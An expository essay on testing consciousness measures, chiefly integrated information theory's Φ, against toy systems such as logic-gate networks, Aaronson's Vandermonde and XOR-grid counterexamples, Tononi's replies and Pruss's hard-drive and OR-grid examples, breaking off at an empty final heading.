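# Testing consciousness measures on logic circuits and toy machines

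## Consciousness measures and how a simple system can test them

A consciousness measure is a rule for judging, from a description of a system, whether, or how much, the system is conscious. Neuroscientists and philosophers mostly want such rules for hard cases such as patients who cannot speak, newborn babies, octopuses and computers. But some measures don't depend on anything specific to brains. They apply to any collection of parts that have states and influence one another, whether a human cortex or a handful of logic gates. Critics and defenders therefore build toy systems, which are circuits, networks or programs simple enough that a person can write down all their workings. They calculate what a measure returns for these systems and argue over whether anyone should accept the result.

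Physicists have long worked in a similar way. The Ising model reduces a magnet to a grid of points that each have two states and interact only with their neighbours, and it still reproduces the sudden loss of magnetisation at a critical temperature. Albantakis (2025) draws this comparison in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, but points out that physicists can check the Ising model against a real magnet, while nobody can check whether a toy circuit is conscious.

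### Why a general measure has to give a verdict on small machines

A theorist who holds that certain features are enough for consciousness in any physical system must also count a system stripped of everything those features don't require as conscious, if only barely. Albantakis, who has helped develop one of the theories at issue, thinks this is unavoidable for any principled account.

A theorist can avoid the result in two ways. One is to add a condition, such as a minimum size or a living substrate. Albantakis calls this unscientific when the condition explains nothing and only excludes an embarrassing case. That seems fair, but a condition can have independent support, as when someone already thinks, on biological grounds, that metabolism matters to experience. The other way is to claim only that a certain mechanism suffices for consciousness in healthy adult humans. Toy circuits are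 then not counterexamples, but the theory also doesn't apply to infants, animals or machines.

Four theories come up repeatedly in these disputes. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced, is the theory that consciousness is a system's irreducible causal power over itself. Φ (phi) is its measure of how much a system's causal workings exceed those of its parts. The definition of Φ has changed between versions of the theory, the latest major one being 4.0. Global workspace theory is the theory that information is conscious when a system broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Its neural version places the broadcasting in widespread association areas of the cortex, especially the prefrontal cortex. Recurrent processing theory links consciousness to signals that later stages of perception send back to earlier ones. On this view, a single sweep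 of activity forward from the eyes, with no signals returning, would be unconscious. Higher-order theory is the theory that a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in it. Someone whose brain registered a red light but who did not represent herself as seeing red would not consciously see it.

IIT has by far the most explicit mathematics of the four, so most of the numerical tests concern it. The test systems are small because the calculation grows exponentially with the number of parts. A system of *n* two-state parts has 2ⁿ states and 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways of dividing it in two. Four parts give 16 states and 7 divisions, while forty give about a trillion states and 550 billion divisions. A full analysis must also repeat the work for every subset of the parts. Albantakis says the typical IIT example has three to six units. Even with faster computers, exact calculation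 is still practical only for relatively small networks, according to *Beyond mimicry*, a January 2026 paper.

Knowing every state of a system also makes its score easier to check. A brain's score is an estimate from noisy recordings, so a defender of the measure can always blame an awkward result on the estimate. Anyone can recalculate the score of a four-gate circuit, so any disagreement has to be about what the score means.

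### Gates, update rules and wiring

A logic gate outputs 0 or 1 according to a fixed rule applied to its inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one input is 1, and an XOR gate when exactly one input is 1. A network of gates runs in steps. At each step, every gate applies its rule to the states its inputs had one step earlier, and the result is its new state. Together, the gates' rules make up the network's state-update rule.

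Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch use a network of three gates to explain IIT in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015). Gate A is an OR gate, B an AND gate and C an XOR gate, and each takes the other two as its inputs. If only A starts at 1, then only C is at 1 one step later. The step after that, only A is at 1 again, so the network alternates between these two states forever. The present state of a single gate also constrains the system's past and future. If C is at 0 now, A and B must have been equal one step ago, and B will be at 0 one step from now. The later versions of Φ are calculated from constraints of this kind.

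This network is recurrent, meaning its components influence one another in loops. In a feed-forward system, influence never returns to an earlier component, as in a chain where gate 1 drives gate 2 and gate 2 drives gate 3. An engineer can often get the same output from either kind of system.

### Effective information in three two-bit systems

The oldest version of Φ is based on effective information, which measures how much one part of a system can affect another. To calculate it, we divide a system into parts A and B, hold B fixed, set A at random with all its states equally likely, and let the system run for one step. The effective information from A to B is the entropy of B's next state, in bits. Entropy is Shannon's measure of uncertainty, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* runs over the probabilities of the possible outcomes. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome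 has an entropy of 0.

Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, defined the quantity as the mutual information between a randomised A and the response of B. For a machine with no randomness of its own, the two definitions agree, because with B held fixed only A can make B's next state vary. If an observer only watched A and B run, a correlation between them might come from B's influence on A or from something that drives both. When the experimenter instead sets A by tossing coins, any variation in B comes from A.

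Three two-bit systems illustrate effective information. In the first, each bit's next state is a copy of its own present state. If A is randomised while B is held at 0, B's next state is always 0, so the effective information from A to B is 0 bits. By the same reasoning, it is also 0 bits from B to A. In the second system, each bit copies the other. If A is randomised while B is held fixed, B's next state is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the effective information from A to B is 1 bit, and it is also 1 bit from B to A. In the third system, A copies itself and B copies A. Randomising A again gives 1 bit from A to B, but randomising B has no effect on A, so the effective information from B to A is 0 bits.

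Tononi's 2004 method for calculating Φ adds the values for the two directions. A pair of bits can be divided in only one way, so this sum is Φ.

| Update rule | A to B | B to A | Φ in the 2004 version | Whole pair under one-directional cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bit copies itself | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | Zero |
| Each bit copies the other | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | Above zero |
| A copies itself, B copies A | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Zero |

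If all three machines start with both bits at 1, they stay in that state forever. Their histories are then identical, but their 2004 scores are 0, 2 and 1, because the scores depend on what would happen if someone interfered. Tononi openly accepts this. He treats consciousness as a potential of the system, and infers that a brain would be unconscious if the connections between its neurons were blocked and outside stimulation made them all fire exactly as yours do.

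Larger systems can be divided into parts in many ways. Each division is called a partition, and Φ is meant to capture the weakest link, where cutting the system loses the least information. Choosing the partition with the lowest effective information would nearly always favour cutting off one small part, because two parts cannot share more information than the smaller one can hold. Tononi therefore divides each partition's effective information by the capacity of its smaller part, chooses the partition with the lowest ratio, and reports that partition's original effective information as Φ. *Measuring Integrated Information*, which compares several candidate measures, describes the same two-step procedure for the whole family, whose members differ in how they quantify the loss.

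### One-directional cuts

Because the 2004 formula adds the two directions, it gives 1 bit to the pair in which B copies A, even though removing B would not change A's behavior. The same thing happens in larger systems. Tononi analyzed two four-element systems whose elements take graded levels of activity. In one, a single element drives the other three, and in the other, the elements form a chain. Neither system has any feedback, yet each gets a Φ of 10 bits.

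Later versions close this gap by cutting connections in one direction at a time. Version 3.0, set out by Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, tests a system with these one-way cuts. The version 4.0 papers generalize the idea. A partition in *System Integrated Information* splits the system into two or more parts and severs each part's inputs, its outputs, or both. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* measures how much a cut reduces how strongly the system specifies its own next state, does the same for its previous state, and keeps the smaller reduction.

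In the one-way pair, one of the permitted cuts severs only the influence of B on A. B has no influence on A, so this cut changes nothing. The score depends on the least damaging cut, so the pair as a whole scores zero. With the two bits that copy each other, every cut changes something, because severing either direction turns one bit's next state from a certainty into an even chance.

The argument extends to feed-forward systems of any size. As Tononi and Koch explain, the input layer depends entirely on things outside the network, and the output layer has no effect on the rest of it, so neither can belong to an integrated whole. Removing those layers puts the next ones in the same position, and the argument repeats until no layers remain.

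Tononi and Koch derive the requirement from the unity of experience. They argue that for a system to exist as one thing from its own point of view, every part must both affect the rest and be affected by it. This is an argument about what unity involves, and though it may be attractive, no measurement of a brain or a circuit forced the change. The change also creates a problem, because a measure that gives zero to every feed-forward system will give different values to pairs of machines that no outside observer can tell apart.

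### The photodiode

The photodiode is a favourite example in IIT, though its role has changed over the years. In 2004, Tononi used it as a contrast to a conscious person. Both face a screen that turns on and off. The person says "light" or "dark", and the photodiode beeps or stays silent. Both can tell the two states apart, but Tononi writes that the photodiode presumably does not consciously see anything. He explains that it rules out only one alternative, which gives 1 bit of information, whereas a person who sees a lit screen rules out every other scene she could have seen.

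A large quantity of information is not enough for consciousness, which he illustrates with a camera. A sensor chip made of a million two-state photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible states, or 1,000,000 bits. But the photodiodes do not interact, so the camera would perform exactly as before if the chip were cut into a million pieces. The chip as a whole therefore integrates no information. The version 2.0 papers, *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2008) and *Qualia* (2009), repeat the comparison, and *Qualia* still says that the photodiode "presumably" sees nothing.

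The 2004 paper also concludes that any physical system has experience to the extent that it integrates information. This was already in some tension with its treatment of the photodiode, since 1 bit is more than zero. Tononi's method excluded the photodiode because its search for integrated subsets begins with sets of two elements, and a lone sensor is only one. In 2013 he and Koch published *Can a photodiode be conscious?* in the New York Review of Books, and the 2014 paper describes a photodiode that is minimally conscious. It has two parts, a detector and a predictor, with a connection from the predictor back to the detector. Tononi and Koch describe a similar circuit, a sensor with a memory element, as having "a modicum of experience", in which it could distinguish only "this" from "not this". They compare it to matter one degree above absolute zero, which contains some heat though nobody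 would call it warm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* presents the two-element photodiode as the simplest possible example of consciousness, provided it is not part of a larger system with a higher Φ.

The device changed as well as the opinion about it. The 2014 photodiode contains a loop, like the two bits that copy each other, whereas an ordinary light sensor that drives a beeper is feed-forward and scores zero as a whole under one-directional cuts. Tononi also became more willing to accept that a tiny machine could be conscious. *The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015), a critique of the theory, reports that he came to say he found it intuitive that a single photodiode could be conscious.

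### Three kinds of test

Critics use simple systems against a measure in three different ways, and the arguments do not need the same premises.

The best-known test uses a system that scores high and seems unconscious. The argument is that if the system has a high score but is not conscious, a high score is not sufficient for consciousness. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, made this argument against integrated information theory (IIT) in 2014. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he says he was attacking IIT's implication that a simple circuit for decoding error-correcting codes would, if large enough, have a consciousness far exceeding ours. He and Tononi came to agree that a plain grid of XOR gates can also reach an arbitrarily high score. The argument is valid and the score can be calculated, so the premise left to dispute is that the circuit is not conscious. Aaronson supports that premise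 by intuition, and how much an intuition about a circuit can count as evidence is also disputed.

Even if the argument succeeds, integrated information could still be necessary for consciousness, and Cerullo, who rejects the theory, allows that it might be. The size of the score also matters. Defenders can accept a tiny positive score, as Tononi and Koch do when they compare it to heat near absolute zero, but that reply doesn't help them with a circuit that scores higher than a human being.

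The matched-pair argument doesn't depend on any opinion about which machines are conscious. A matched pair is two systems that behave alike but that a measure scores differently. Anyone who tests a measure on other people has to rely on what they do, including what they report. Since the two systems do and report the same things, no observation of their behaviour can favour the measure over a rival that scores them equally. The measure might still be true, but nobody could find that out from behaviour. IIT's developers publish such pairs as a result of the theory. Oizumi and colleagues include a recurrent system with a positive Φ and a feed-forward system that does the same job with a Φ of zero, and they call the latter a true "zombie". IIT's developers dispute the premise that the evidence must come from behaviour. Albantakis replies that healthy adults can check their reports against their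 own experience, and that the feed-forward substitute would have no experience to check against. Whether this reply succeeds depends largely on whether a check that only the subject can carry out should count as a scientific test, which the pair of machines cannot settle.

The remaining kind of test is to look for a system on which the measure gives no single answer. According to IIT, each experience is definite, with a particular content and a particular quantity. If Φ is that quantity, its definition must give exactly one value for every system. If it gives two values for some system, the definition is at best unfinished. This test of definiteness requires neither an intuition about circuits nor a view about evidence.

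Under the 2004 recipe, a system of four bits can have an ambiguous Φ. Suppose B copies A, C copies B and A copies C, forming a ring. A fourth bit, D, copies A and drives nothing. Separating D from the ring gives an effective information of 1 bit, and D can hold 1 bit, so the ratio of effective information to capacity is 1. Separating A and D from B and C gives 1 bit in each direction, or 2 bits in total, and each side can hold 2 bits, so the ratio is also 1. No other division has a lower ratio, so these two tie for weakest link. But Φ is the effective information before dividing by capacity, which is 1 bit for the first separation and 2 bits for the second. Tononi's definition has no rule for choosing between them.

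A theorist can always add a rule to break a tie, but must then give some reason why experience should follow it. Version 4.0 does contain a rule for a different tie. When two or more states are equally good candidates for the one a system specifies as its cause or effect, the system counts as specifying the one with the highest integrated information. This rule is derived from a general principle called maximal existence, which provides a reason for it, whether or not one accepts the principle.

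A theory without a formula can have the same problem. Albantakis observes that global workspace theory has no agreed rule for nested or overlapping workspaces. If a large workspace contains a smaller one that also meets the criteria, the theory does not determine whether there is one conscious system or two.

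## Error-correcting circuits and grids of XOR gates

Aaronson ran into a tie like the one in the four-bit ring when he took up the physicist Max Tegmark's challenge to turn his doubts about IIT into a calculation. *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, from May 2014, describes a system that only multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix. Its Φ grows without limit as the list gets longer, and Aaronson thought that no sane person would regard it as particularly conscious.

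### A matrix whose score has no upper limit

Aaronson worked with a simplified form of the 2004 measure. His system has *n* components, each holding one value from a finite set, and an update rule that turns the *n* present values into the *n* next values. If EI(A→B) stands for the effective information from A to B, the total for a division into parts A and B is

Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A).

He normalises this total by dividing it by the number of components in the smaller part. Tononi divides by the smaller part's capacity in bits, which gives the same weakest link whenever all components have the same number of possible values. Φ is again the weakest link's total before normalising.

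The update rule uses arithmetic that wraps around at a prime *p*, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock, so each component holds a number from 0 to *p* − 1. The Vandermonde matrix V has the entry *i*^(*j*−1) in row *i* and column *j*. Multiplying by V treats the present values as the coefficients of a polynomial and gives component *i* the polynomial's value at *i*.

With *n* = 4 and *p* = 17, if the components hold 5, 0, 1 and 0, the polynomial is 5 + *t*². Its values at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 6, 9, 14 and 21, and 21 wraps around to 4, so the next state is 6, 9, 14, 4.

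When *p* is large enough, every submatrix of V has full rank, so any group of outputs carries as much information about any group of inputs as the sizes of the two groups allow. Suppose we separate components 1 and 2 from components 3 and 4, hold 3 and 4 fixed, and set 1 and 2 at random. The next values of 3 and 4 are then equally likely to be any of 17 × 17 = 289 pairs, which gives 8.17 bits. The other direction also gives 8.17 bits, so the total is 16.35 (the figures are rounded), and dividing by 2 gives a normalised value of 8.17. If we instead separate one component from the other three, each direction can carry only the information in one component, which is log₂ 17 or about 4.09 bits. The total is 8.17, and the normalised value is the same because we divide by 1.

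| Division of four components, *p* = 17 | V: total | V: normalised | W: total | W: normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One against three (four such divisions) | 8.17 | 8.17 | 8.17 | 8.17 |
| {1,2} against {3,4} | 16.35 | 8.17 | 8.17 | 4.09 |
| {1,3} against {2,4} | 16.35 | 8.17 | 16.35 | 8.17 |
| {1,4} against {2,3} | 16.35 | 8.17 | 16.35 | 8.17 |

With V, all seven divisions tie for weakest link, so Φ could be either 8.17 or 16.35 bits. The gap widens as the system grows, because the tied totals range from 2 log₂ *p* to *n* log₂ *p*. Aaronson concluded that Φ was undefined for this system.

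He got round the problem with a second matrix, W, which consists of the first half of V's rows, each written twice. (He takes *n* to be a multiple of 4.) In the small example, components 1 and 2 now receive the polynomial's value at 1, and components 3 and 4 receive its value at 2, so the state 5, 0, 1, 0 leads to 6, 6, 9, 9. If we randomise components 1 and 2, the next values of 3 and 4 vary but are always equal to each other, so there are 17 possible outcomes (4.09 bits) instead of 289. The division {1,2} against {3,4} therefore has a normalised value of 4.09, and no other division has one below 8.17. Φ is now well defined, at 8.17 of the 16.35 bits that the four components can hold.

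Aaronson proved the general case, which takes only a few lines. We count in units of log₂ *p* and let the smaller part, A, contain a fraction *c* of the components. No row of W appears more than twice, so at least half the rows in each part are distinct. It follows that EI(B→A) is at least |A|/2 and that EI(A→B) is at least |A| or |B|/2, whichever is smaller. Adding these and dividing by |A| gives a normalised value of at least

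1/2 + min{1, 1/(2*c*) − 1/2}.

This equals 1 when *c* is one half and exceeds 1 when *c* is smaller, so the weakest link must be an even split. Among even splits, those that never separate a row from its duplicate all have the same, lowest total, which makes Φ = (*n*/2) log₂ *p*.

Aaronson calls the step from V to W an "ironic little hack" because he raised the score by making the system less integrated. Duplicating rows halved the information that flows between the two halves of the system. This lowered the normalised value of the even split, so the recipe now selects that split, which has a large total. If we settle V's tie cautiously, by taking the lowest tied total, V scores 2 log₂ *p* at any size. With *n* components, W scores *n*/4 times as much, though by any ordinary standard V mixes its inputs more thoroughly. Aaronson thought that someone might repair this by adjusting the definition,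 and he did not rest his case on it.

His argument depends on how high Φ can be in a system that only evaluates polynomials. With *n* around 10¹⁴, which he thought existing computers could manage, the formula gives more than 2 × 10¹⁵ bits, and he took this to exceed any plausible upper bound for the human brain. Reed–Solomon codes, which protect the data on CDs and DVDs, also work by evaluating polynomials. The encoder treats a message as the coefficients of a polynomial and stores the polynomial's values at more points than the message needs, so that a player can reconstruct the message when a scratch destroys some of the values. The code works because every stored value depends on every coefficient, and the same dependence produces the high Φ.

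The formula for W is a theorem. For the rest of the argument, Aaronson explicitly assumes that humans are more conscious than DVD players, whatever exactly we mean by consciousness.

### Circuits with few wires

In the matrix systems, every component depends directly on nearly every other, and no real chip is wired that way. A physical circuit for multiplying by W would consist of many gates, each connected to a few others, and its score might be much lower than the matrix's. Aaronson reports in *Integrated Information Theory*, a follow-up post of June 2014, that Tononi considered a matrix a mathematical abstraction with no Φ and held that only an actual circuit for the multiplication has one. If so, the calculation for W doesn't directly give the score of any machine.

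Aaronson had foreseen the worry about wiring and pointed to low-density parity-check codes. A parity check is an XOR of several bits, which gives 0 when an even number of them are 1. The sender chooses the transmitted bits so that every check gives 0, and the receiver locates errors from the checks that give 1. "Low-density" means that each check uses only a few bits, but the checks overlap so that any large set of outputs still depends heavily on any large set of inputs.

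These codes rely on a type of network called an expander. Aaronson describes one with *n* points on the left and *n* on the right, in which any *k* points on the left connect to at least (1 + ε)*k* points on the right, or to all *n* if (1 + ε)*k* is larger than *n*, for some fixed ε above zero. Three connections per point are enough, and choosing them at random usually works. If we put an XOR gate at each point on the right, cutting the network into two large parts severs a number of dependencies proportional to *n*.

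Aaronson did not calculate Φ for any of these sparse circuits. He says that one would have to "muck around a bit" to rule out a lopsided division with a lower normalised value, but he feels safe in asserting that it can be done. He also claims that similar systems exist whose components are bits rather than numbers up to *p*. To the objection that a multiplication runs once and halts, with no feedback, he replies that the output could be fed back in, so that the system goes from *x* to W*x* to W²*x* and so on, and that the integrated information "should" stay the same. This last claim is safe under his formula, which considers only a single step. His claims about sparse circuits are credible because he is a specialist in this mathematics, but he gave no proof of them.

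A reader objected that large expanders are hard to build because there isn't enough room for the wires. Aaronson agreed, but replied that brains have the same problem. Much of the brain's interior is white matter, which connects the outer regions. He compares this to a Cray supercomputer, which has processors on the outside and a tangle of wires in the middle. So if geometry limits the Φ of a circuit, it also limits the Φ of a brain.

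### Lines and square grids

Tononi answered with a fourteen-page essay. He mentioned that Aaronson had not used version 3.0 of IIT but treated this as a minor point, and he accepted the main charge that, according to IIT, a large expander of XOR gates is conscious. He added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious.

Φ grows with the size of a square grid of XOR gates but not with the length of a line of them. Suppose each gate in a line takes the XOR of its left and right neighbours. Cutting the line in the middle removes one input from one gate on each side and loses 1 bit in each direction, so Φ is 2 bits however long the line is. In a square grid of *n* gates, where each gate takes input from its four neighbours, a straight cut down the middle runs past √*n* gates on each side and loses √*n* bits in each direction. Cutting out a small patch loses fewer bits in total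 but more for each gate in the patch, so the weakest link divides the grid into two large pieces. For a million gates, Φ is therefore about 2,000 bits in a square grid, compared with 2 bits in a line.

Aaronson gives these two growth rates, a constant for the line and √*n* for the grid, without a formal proof. The grid scores much lower than W, whose score is proportional to *n*, and as the grid grows, its score approaches zero as a fraction of the information it holds. But the grid's score still has no upper limit, and a grid is far easier to picture than a matrix over a finite field. In his 2019 talk *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, Aaronson presented the grid as an "even simpler counterexample".

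On Aaronson's formula, a network of XOR gates has the same score in every state, because flipping exactly one input of an XOR gate flips its output whatever the other inputs are. A grid of XOR gates therefore keeps its score even when every gate is at 0, where each gate computes 0 from zeros and the grid never changes.

Tononi accepted this as well. He and his colleague David Balduzzi had already distinguished silent elements from those that cannot respond. *Inactive versus inactivated elements* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2009) describes a small network in which no element is firing. Its effective information is 1.2 bits, compared with 4 bits when one particular element fires, so the silent network still specifies an experience, though a smaller one. If they disable an element and replace its connections with noise, the structure collapses. A silent element that could have fired still carries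 information about what happened just before, unlike a disabled one.

### The blank wall and the rope

Tononi accepted the verdict and defended it. In his essay, he invites Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. Tononi argues that this seemingly empty experience contains a great deal of structure. Without having to work anything out, we are aware of countless locations, which ones are to the left of or above others, and which are close together. He reasons that if the experience has this structure, something physical must specify it through its causal powers. A two-dimensional grid has the right causal relations among its parts, "whether the elements are on or off".

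Aaronson first joked that it feels like something to see a wall, but it doesn't follow that it feels like something to be a wall. He later clarified that he didn't think Tononi had made that mistake, but said he had been unable to find another reading. A better reading is that Tononi's grid corresponds to the part of the brain that supports the experience of the wall, and the wall plays no role in the argument. If a grid of neurons produces experienced space because of how its parts influence one another, then a grid of gates with the same influences should produce it too.

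Aaronson's more serious answer was that looking at a rope is also a structured experience. Some points on the rope lie to the left of others, some lie between others, and all of them fall into a single order from one end to the other, unlike the points on a wall. If the structure of an experience is a reason to attribute consciousness to a grid with a matching structure, it is also a reason to attribute consciousness to a line of gates. IIT's defenders could reply only that a line isn't integrated enough, but then the degree of integration decides the question and the appeal to experience adds nothing.

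Another reader doubted that the experience of a blank wall contains all those relations between points from the start. We might work them out when we attend to them, and experiments with very brief displays suggest that people pick up more the longer they look. This objection is fair, and Tononi needs to answer it, because he takes it as given that the experience is rich and infers that its physical basis is too.

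Tononi also reminded Aaronson how often science has overturned common sense, and Aaronson replied that any definition of consciousness must at least get the clearest cases right.

### A theory of experienced space

In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, Haun and Tononi (2019) turned the blank-wall argument into a detailed account. They first described experienced space, which can be empty, like a dark sky or a blank screen. It consists of spots of every size. One spot can include another, two can overlap, and two can join to make a larger one. Location, size, boundary and distance all follow from these relations. They then simulated small systems of units with grid-like connections and used IIT to work out the causal structure of each.

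In IIT, a group of units contributes to the experience only if cutting the group in two loses something. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, explain that in a grid, only contiguous groups meet this condition. Dividing a contiguous group always severs a connection, while a group with a gap can be divided at the gap without severing any. Of the fifteen possible groups of one or more units in a two-by-two grid, thirteen are contiguous and the other two are the diagonal pairs. The contiguous groups overlap in the same pattern as the spots in experienced space, and Haun and Tononi identify the two patterns with each other.

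Since this reasoning concerns only which groups hold together, Haun and Tononi's account of space doesn't require anyone to calculate Φ for a large grid. The account also predicts that changing the connections within a grid-like brain area would warp the space a person experiences, even if the activity in that area stayed the same. Theories that tie experience to activity alone don't predict this.

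A successful experiment would support the claim that grids of neurons underlie experienced space in humans. It would give less support to the claim that a grid of gates has an experience of its own, because human brains contain much besides grids, and someone could hold that a grid determines the spatial character of an experience only where other conditions for having one are already met. *Of maps and grids*, by Grasso, Haun and Tononi, shows that behaviour can do little to settle the question. It compares a grid-like network with a "map-like" one that lacks the sideways connections. Both networks represent a stimulus, act on it and fixate it equally well, but only the grid-like one has the causal structure that IIT requires for experienced space.

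IIT's defenders can also use the account of space to make the inactive grid seem less alarming. Barrett and colleagues grant that its Φ has no upper limit as the grid grows. (They call it an "expander grid", though it is the plain square grid and much less well connected than Aaronson's expanders.) But they argue that its experience would be minimal, an unchanging experience of empty space with no sense of passing time. They suggest describing a conscious state with several numbers, such as average Φ over time, how much the causal structure varies, and how complex it is. The inactive grid would score high on the first and at or near the bottom on the others.

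This helps to some extent, because Aaronson's claim that a circuit could be "unboundedly more conscious" than a person needs an explanation of what there is more of. A contributor to Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* makes the same point against IIT's defenders, who presumably don't mean that the grid has more experiences than we do, or more intense ones. But Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that IIT equates Φ with the quantity of consciousness, so their proposal revises the theory. Their point about change also depends on the grid being inactive. A large XOR grid started with a random mixture of 0s and 1s will generally keep changing state without doing anything we would call thinking.

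### XOR networks under versions 3.0 and 4.0

Aaronson's numbers come from a measure that IIT's developers have since replaced, and the newer versions might give different results. Nobody seems to have published a value of Φ for the Vandermonde system or for a large square grid of XOR gates under version 3.0 or 4.0, partly because PyPhi, the program researchers use to calculate Φ, can handle only about a dozen units. That is enough for a three-by-three grid but probably not for a four-by-four grid.

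*A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) gives version 3.0 values of Φ for three-gate networks in all eight of their states. With three XOR gates, Φ is 1.875 in four of the states and 4.125 in the other four. The average is 3, compared with 2.568 for networks with two XOR gates and an AND or an OR. XOR gates still score well under version 3.0, but the score depends on the state, which it never does for XOR networks on Aaronson's formula. These networks are too small to show how Φ grows as gates are added.

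The closest thing to a recalculation is Mayeux's *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (October 2026), which studies a ring of *N* units under version 4.0. Each unit takes the XOR of its own value and those of the next two units clockwise. The results cover every *N* of eight or more that is not a multiple of 3.

Version 4.0 uses two numbers, and Mayeux proves something about each. The first, system integrated information or φₛ, measures how much a set of units is affected by being cut into parts. A set counts as a conscious system, which IIT calls a complex, only if its φₛ is higher than that of every set that overlaps it. Mayeux proves that, in every state, φₛ is at least 4 for the whole ring and below 4 for every smaller set of its units, so the whole ring is a complex. Aaronson and Tononi had assumed the corresponding point for the square grid,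 and according to Mayeux nobody had previously proved it for any family of systems of growing size.

The second number keeps the name Φ and is the one that IIT identifies with the quantity of consciousness. It adds up contributions from every irreducible group of units within the complex and from every way in which those groups overlap. In the ring, every run of three or more neighbouring units is an irreducible group. A ring of twenty units has at least 81 such runs through any given unit, and any two or more of them overlap there, which already makes about 2⁸¹ combinations. Mayeux's lower limit, for the state in which every unit is at 1, is

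Φ ≥ 2^⌊*N*²/8⌋ · 2^(−*N*) / (2*N*) − 1.

This exceeds 26 million for twenty units and 10⁴⁶ for forty. The all-ones state never changes, because the XOR of three 1s is 1.

The proof assistant Lean has checked both theorems, so an error in the reasoning is very unlikely. Lean cannot check whether Mayeux's formal definitions match those of the published theory. He wrote the formal version himself, and the work is new.

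If the result holds, Aaronson's problem remains in version 4.0, because a system about as simple and idle as his grid has a Φ that grows much faster than any he calculated. The result also changes the argument about the rope, because it means a one-dimensional arrangement can have an enormous Φ under version 4.0. On Aaronson's formula, cutting the ring into two equal arcs gives only 4 bits at any length, so its score can never exceed 4, and he would have grouped it with the line. IIT's developers have also begun to use one-dimensional arrangements in their accounts of experience. Barrett and colleagues report that a directed chain of units accounts for the feeling of passing time, as the grid does for the experience of space.

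However, Aaronson's complaint that the theory is arbitrarily selective still holds. In the June 2014 post, he compared IIT to a theory of temperature on which an ice cube is hotter than the Sun but a popsicle is colder. Mayeux's ring illustrates this. In a ring of forty units, three of the 120 connections cross any gap between neighbours. If we remove those three, influence runs in only one direction along the resulting row. A one-directional cut then makes no difference, so the score of the whole falls to zero and the row no longer counts as one conscious system.

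In another respect, version 4.0 makes Aaronson's argument harder to state. He could say that W would have a higher Φ than a human brain because, on his formula, a system's Φ can't exceed the information it holds. Under version 4.0 it can, as it does in the forty-unit ring, and the brain's own Φ might be too large to write down. The known upper limit for a system of *M* units grows roughly as 2 to the power 2^*M*. Mayeux's ring would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ units to guarantee a higher Φ than every possible system of a hundred units. A real brain may be far below its upper limit, but nobody knows. Some XOR ring has a higher Φ than any given brain, since the ring's Φ has no limit, but nobody knows whether one that large could be built.

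Barrett and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty for both sides, arguing that Φ isn't well defined for real physical systems. The theory requires searching every way of dividing a piece of matter into units and time steps, and for many of those divisions the next state depends on more than the present state, which the formulas don't allow. A real XOR gate is made of transistors, which are made of atoms. If Tononi is right that only physical circuits have a Φ, then the proofs about gates and rings concern idealised machines, and the Φ of a physical grid is as uncertain as that of a brain.

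### Pruss's counterexamples

The philosopher Alexander Pruss thought there were more embarrassing examples for IIT than the square grid. Every part of the grid affects the rest, and IIT's defenders think consciousness consists in exactly that, so they are not troubled to hear that the grid is conscious. He also noted that a working grid would need some way to synchronize its gates, which makes it more complicated than it looks.

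*A very simple counterexample to Integrated Information Theory?* (Pruss, 2024) proposes a system of two components, each with *N* possible states, that swap states at every step. For *N* = 2 this is the pair of bits that copy each other, with a Φ of 2 bits. In general, randomising one component makes the other's next state completely unpredictable, so each direction gives log₂ *N* bits and Φ is 2 log₂ *N*. There is only one way to divide two components, so ties and normalisation don't matter. Pruss's example is two hard drives that endlessly exchange their contents. He adds that the drives might hold identical data, in which case the swaps change nothing.

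Aaronson's systems score high because they have many components with elaborate dependencies among them, whereas Pruss's has only two components and scores high because each has a great many possible states. Having so few components makes it harder to believe that the system is conscious, but as Pruss points out, it also makes the example easier to block by changing the measure. One remedy is to divide Φ by the logarithm of the number of states each component can have, which brings the score down to 2 for every *N*. Another is to break each component into bits, in whichever way gives the lowest Φ. Two components with four states each become four bits, in which the first bits of the two components swap with each other and so do the second bits. The two pairs don't affect each other, so separating them changes nothing and Φ is zero. The second remedy seems natural for real hard drives, since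 they store bits.

Pruss says that Aaronson's examples are unaffected because their components are binary. This is true of the XOR grid, but the components of the Vandermonde system have *p* states. W's Φ still grows with *n* under the first remedy, though, because dividing it by log₂ *p* leaves *n*/2. Pruss was working with Aaronson's simplified formula, and he allowed that the official version 4.0 might already contain a remedy.

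Eight days later, Pruss (2024) offered another system in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, with one *N*-by-*N* grid of bits on top of another. The lower grid holds inputs, all set to 0. Each bit of the upper grid is the OR of the input directly beneath it and that input's immediate neighbours. The zeros matter because a single input of 1 fixes an OR gate's output at 1, whereas a gate whose known inputs are all 0 still depends on the unknown ones. In what he calls a "handwavy" proof, Pruss argues that Φ is at least proportional to *N*, the same growth rate as for the square grid. He settles ties by taking the lowest total, the choice least favourable to his conclusion.

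This system is feed-forward, since no input depends on any other bit and no output affects anything. It lacks the mutual influence that makes the XOR grid look integrated, so a large Φ is even more absurd here. But the example works only against the older measure, because the one-directional cuts in versions 3.0 and 4.0 give the network as a whole a Φ of zero.

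## Networks of two to nine neurons

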